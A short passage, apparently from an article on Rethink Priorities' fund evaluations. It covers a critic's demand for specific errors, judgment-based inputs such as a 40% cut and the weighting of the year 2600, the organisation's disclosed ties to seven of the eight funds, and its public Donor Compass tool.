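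Davis's request for specific errors is fair for inputs that have a right answer. It is less useful for inputs such as the 40% cut or the weight on the year 2600, where a critic can propose a different number but can't show that the published one is wrong. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from, or done commissioned research for, the organisations behind seven of the eight funds, and says it has no part in their grant decisions. Donors who distrust its choices can enter their own in the Donor Compass, a public tool that runs a version of the same model.
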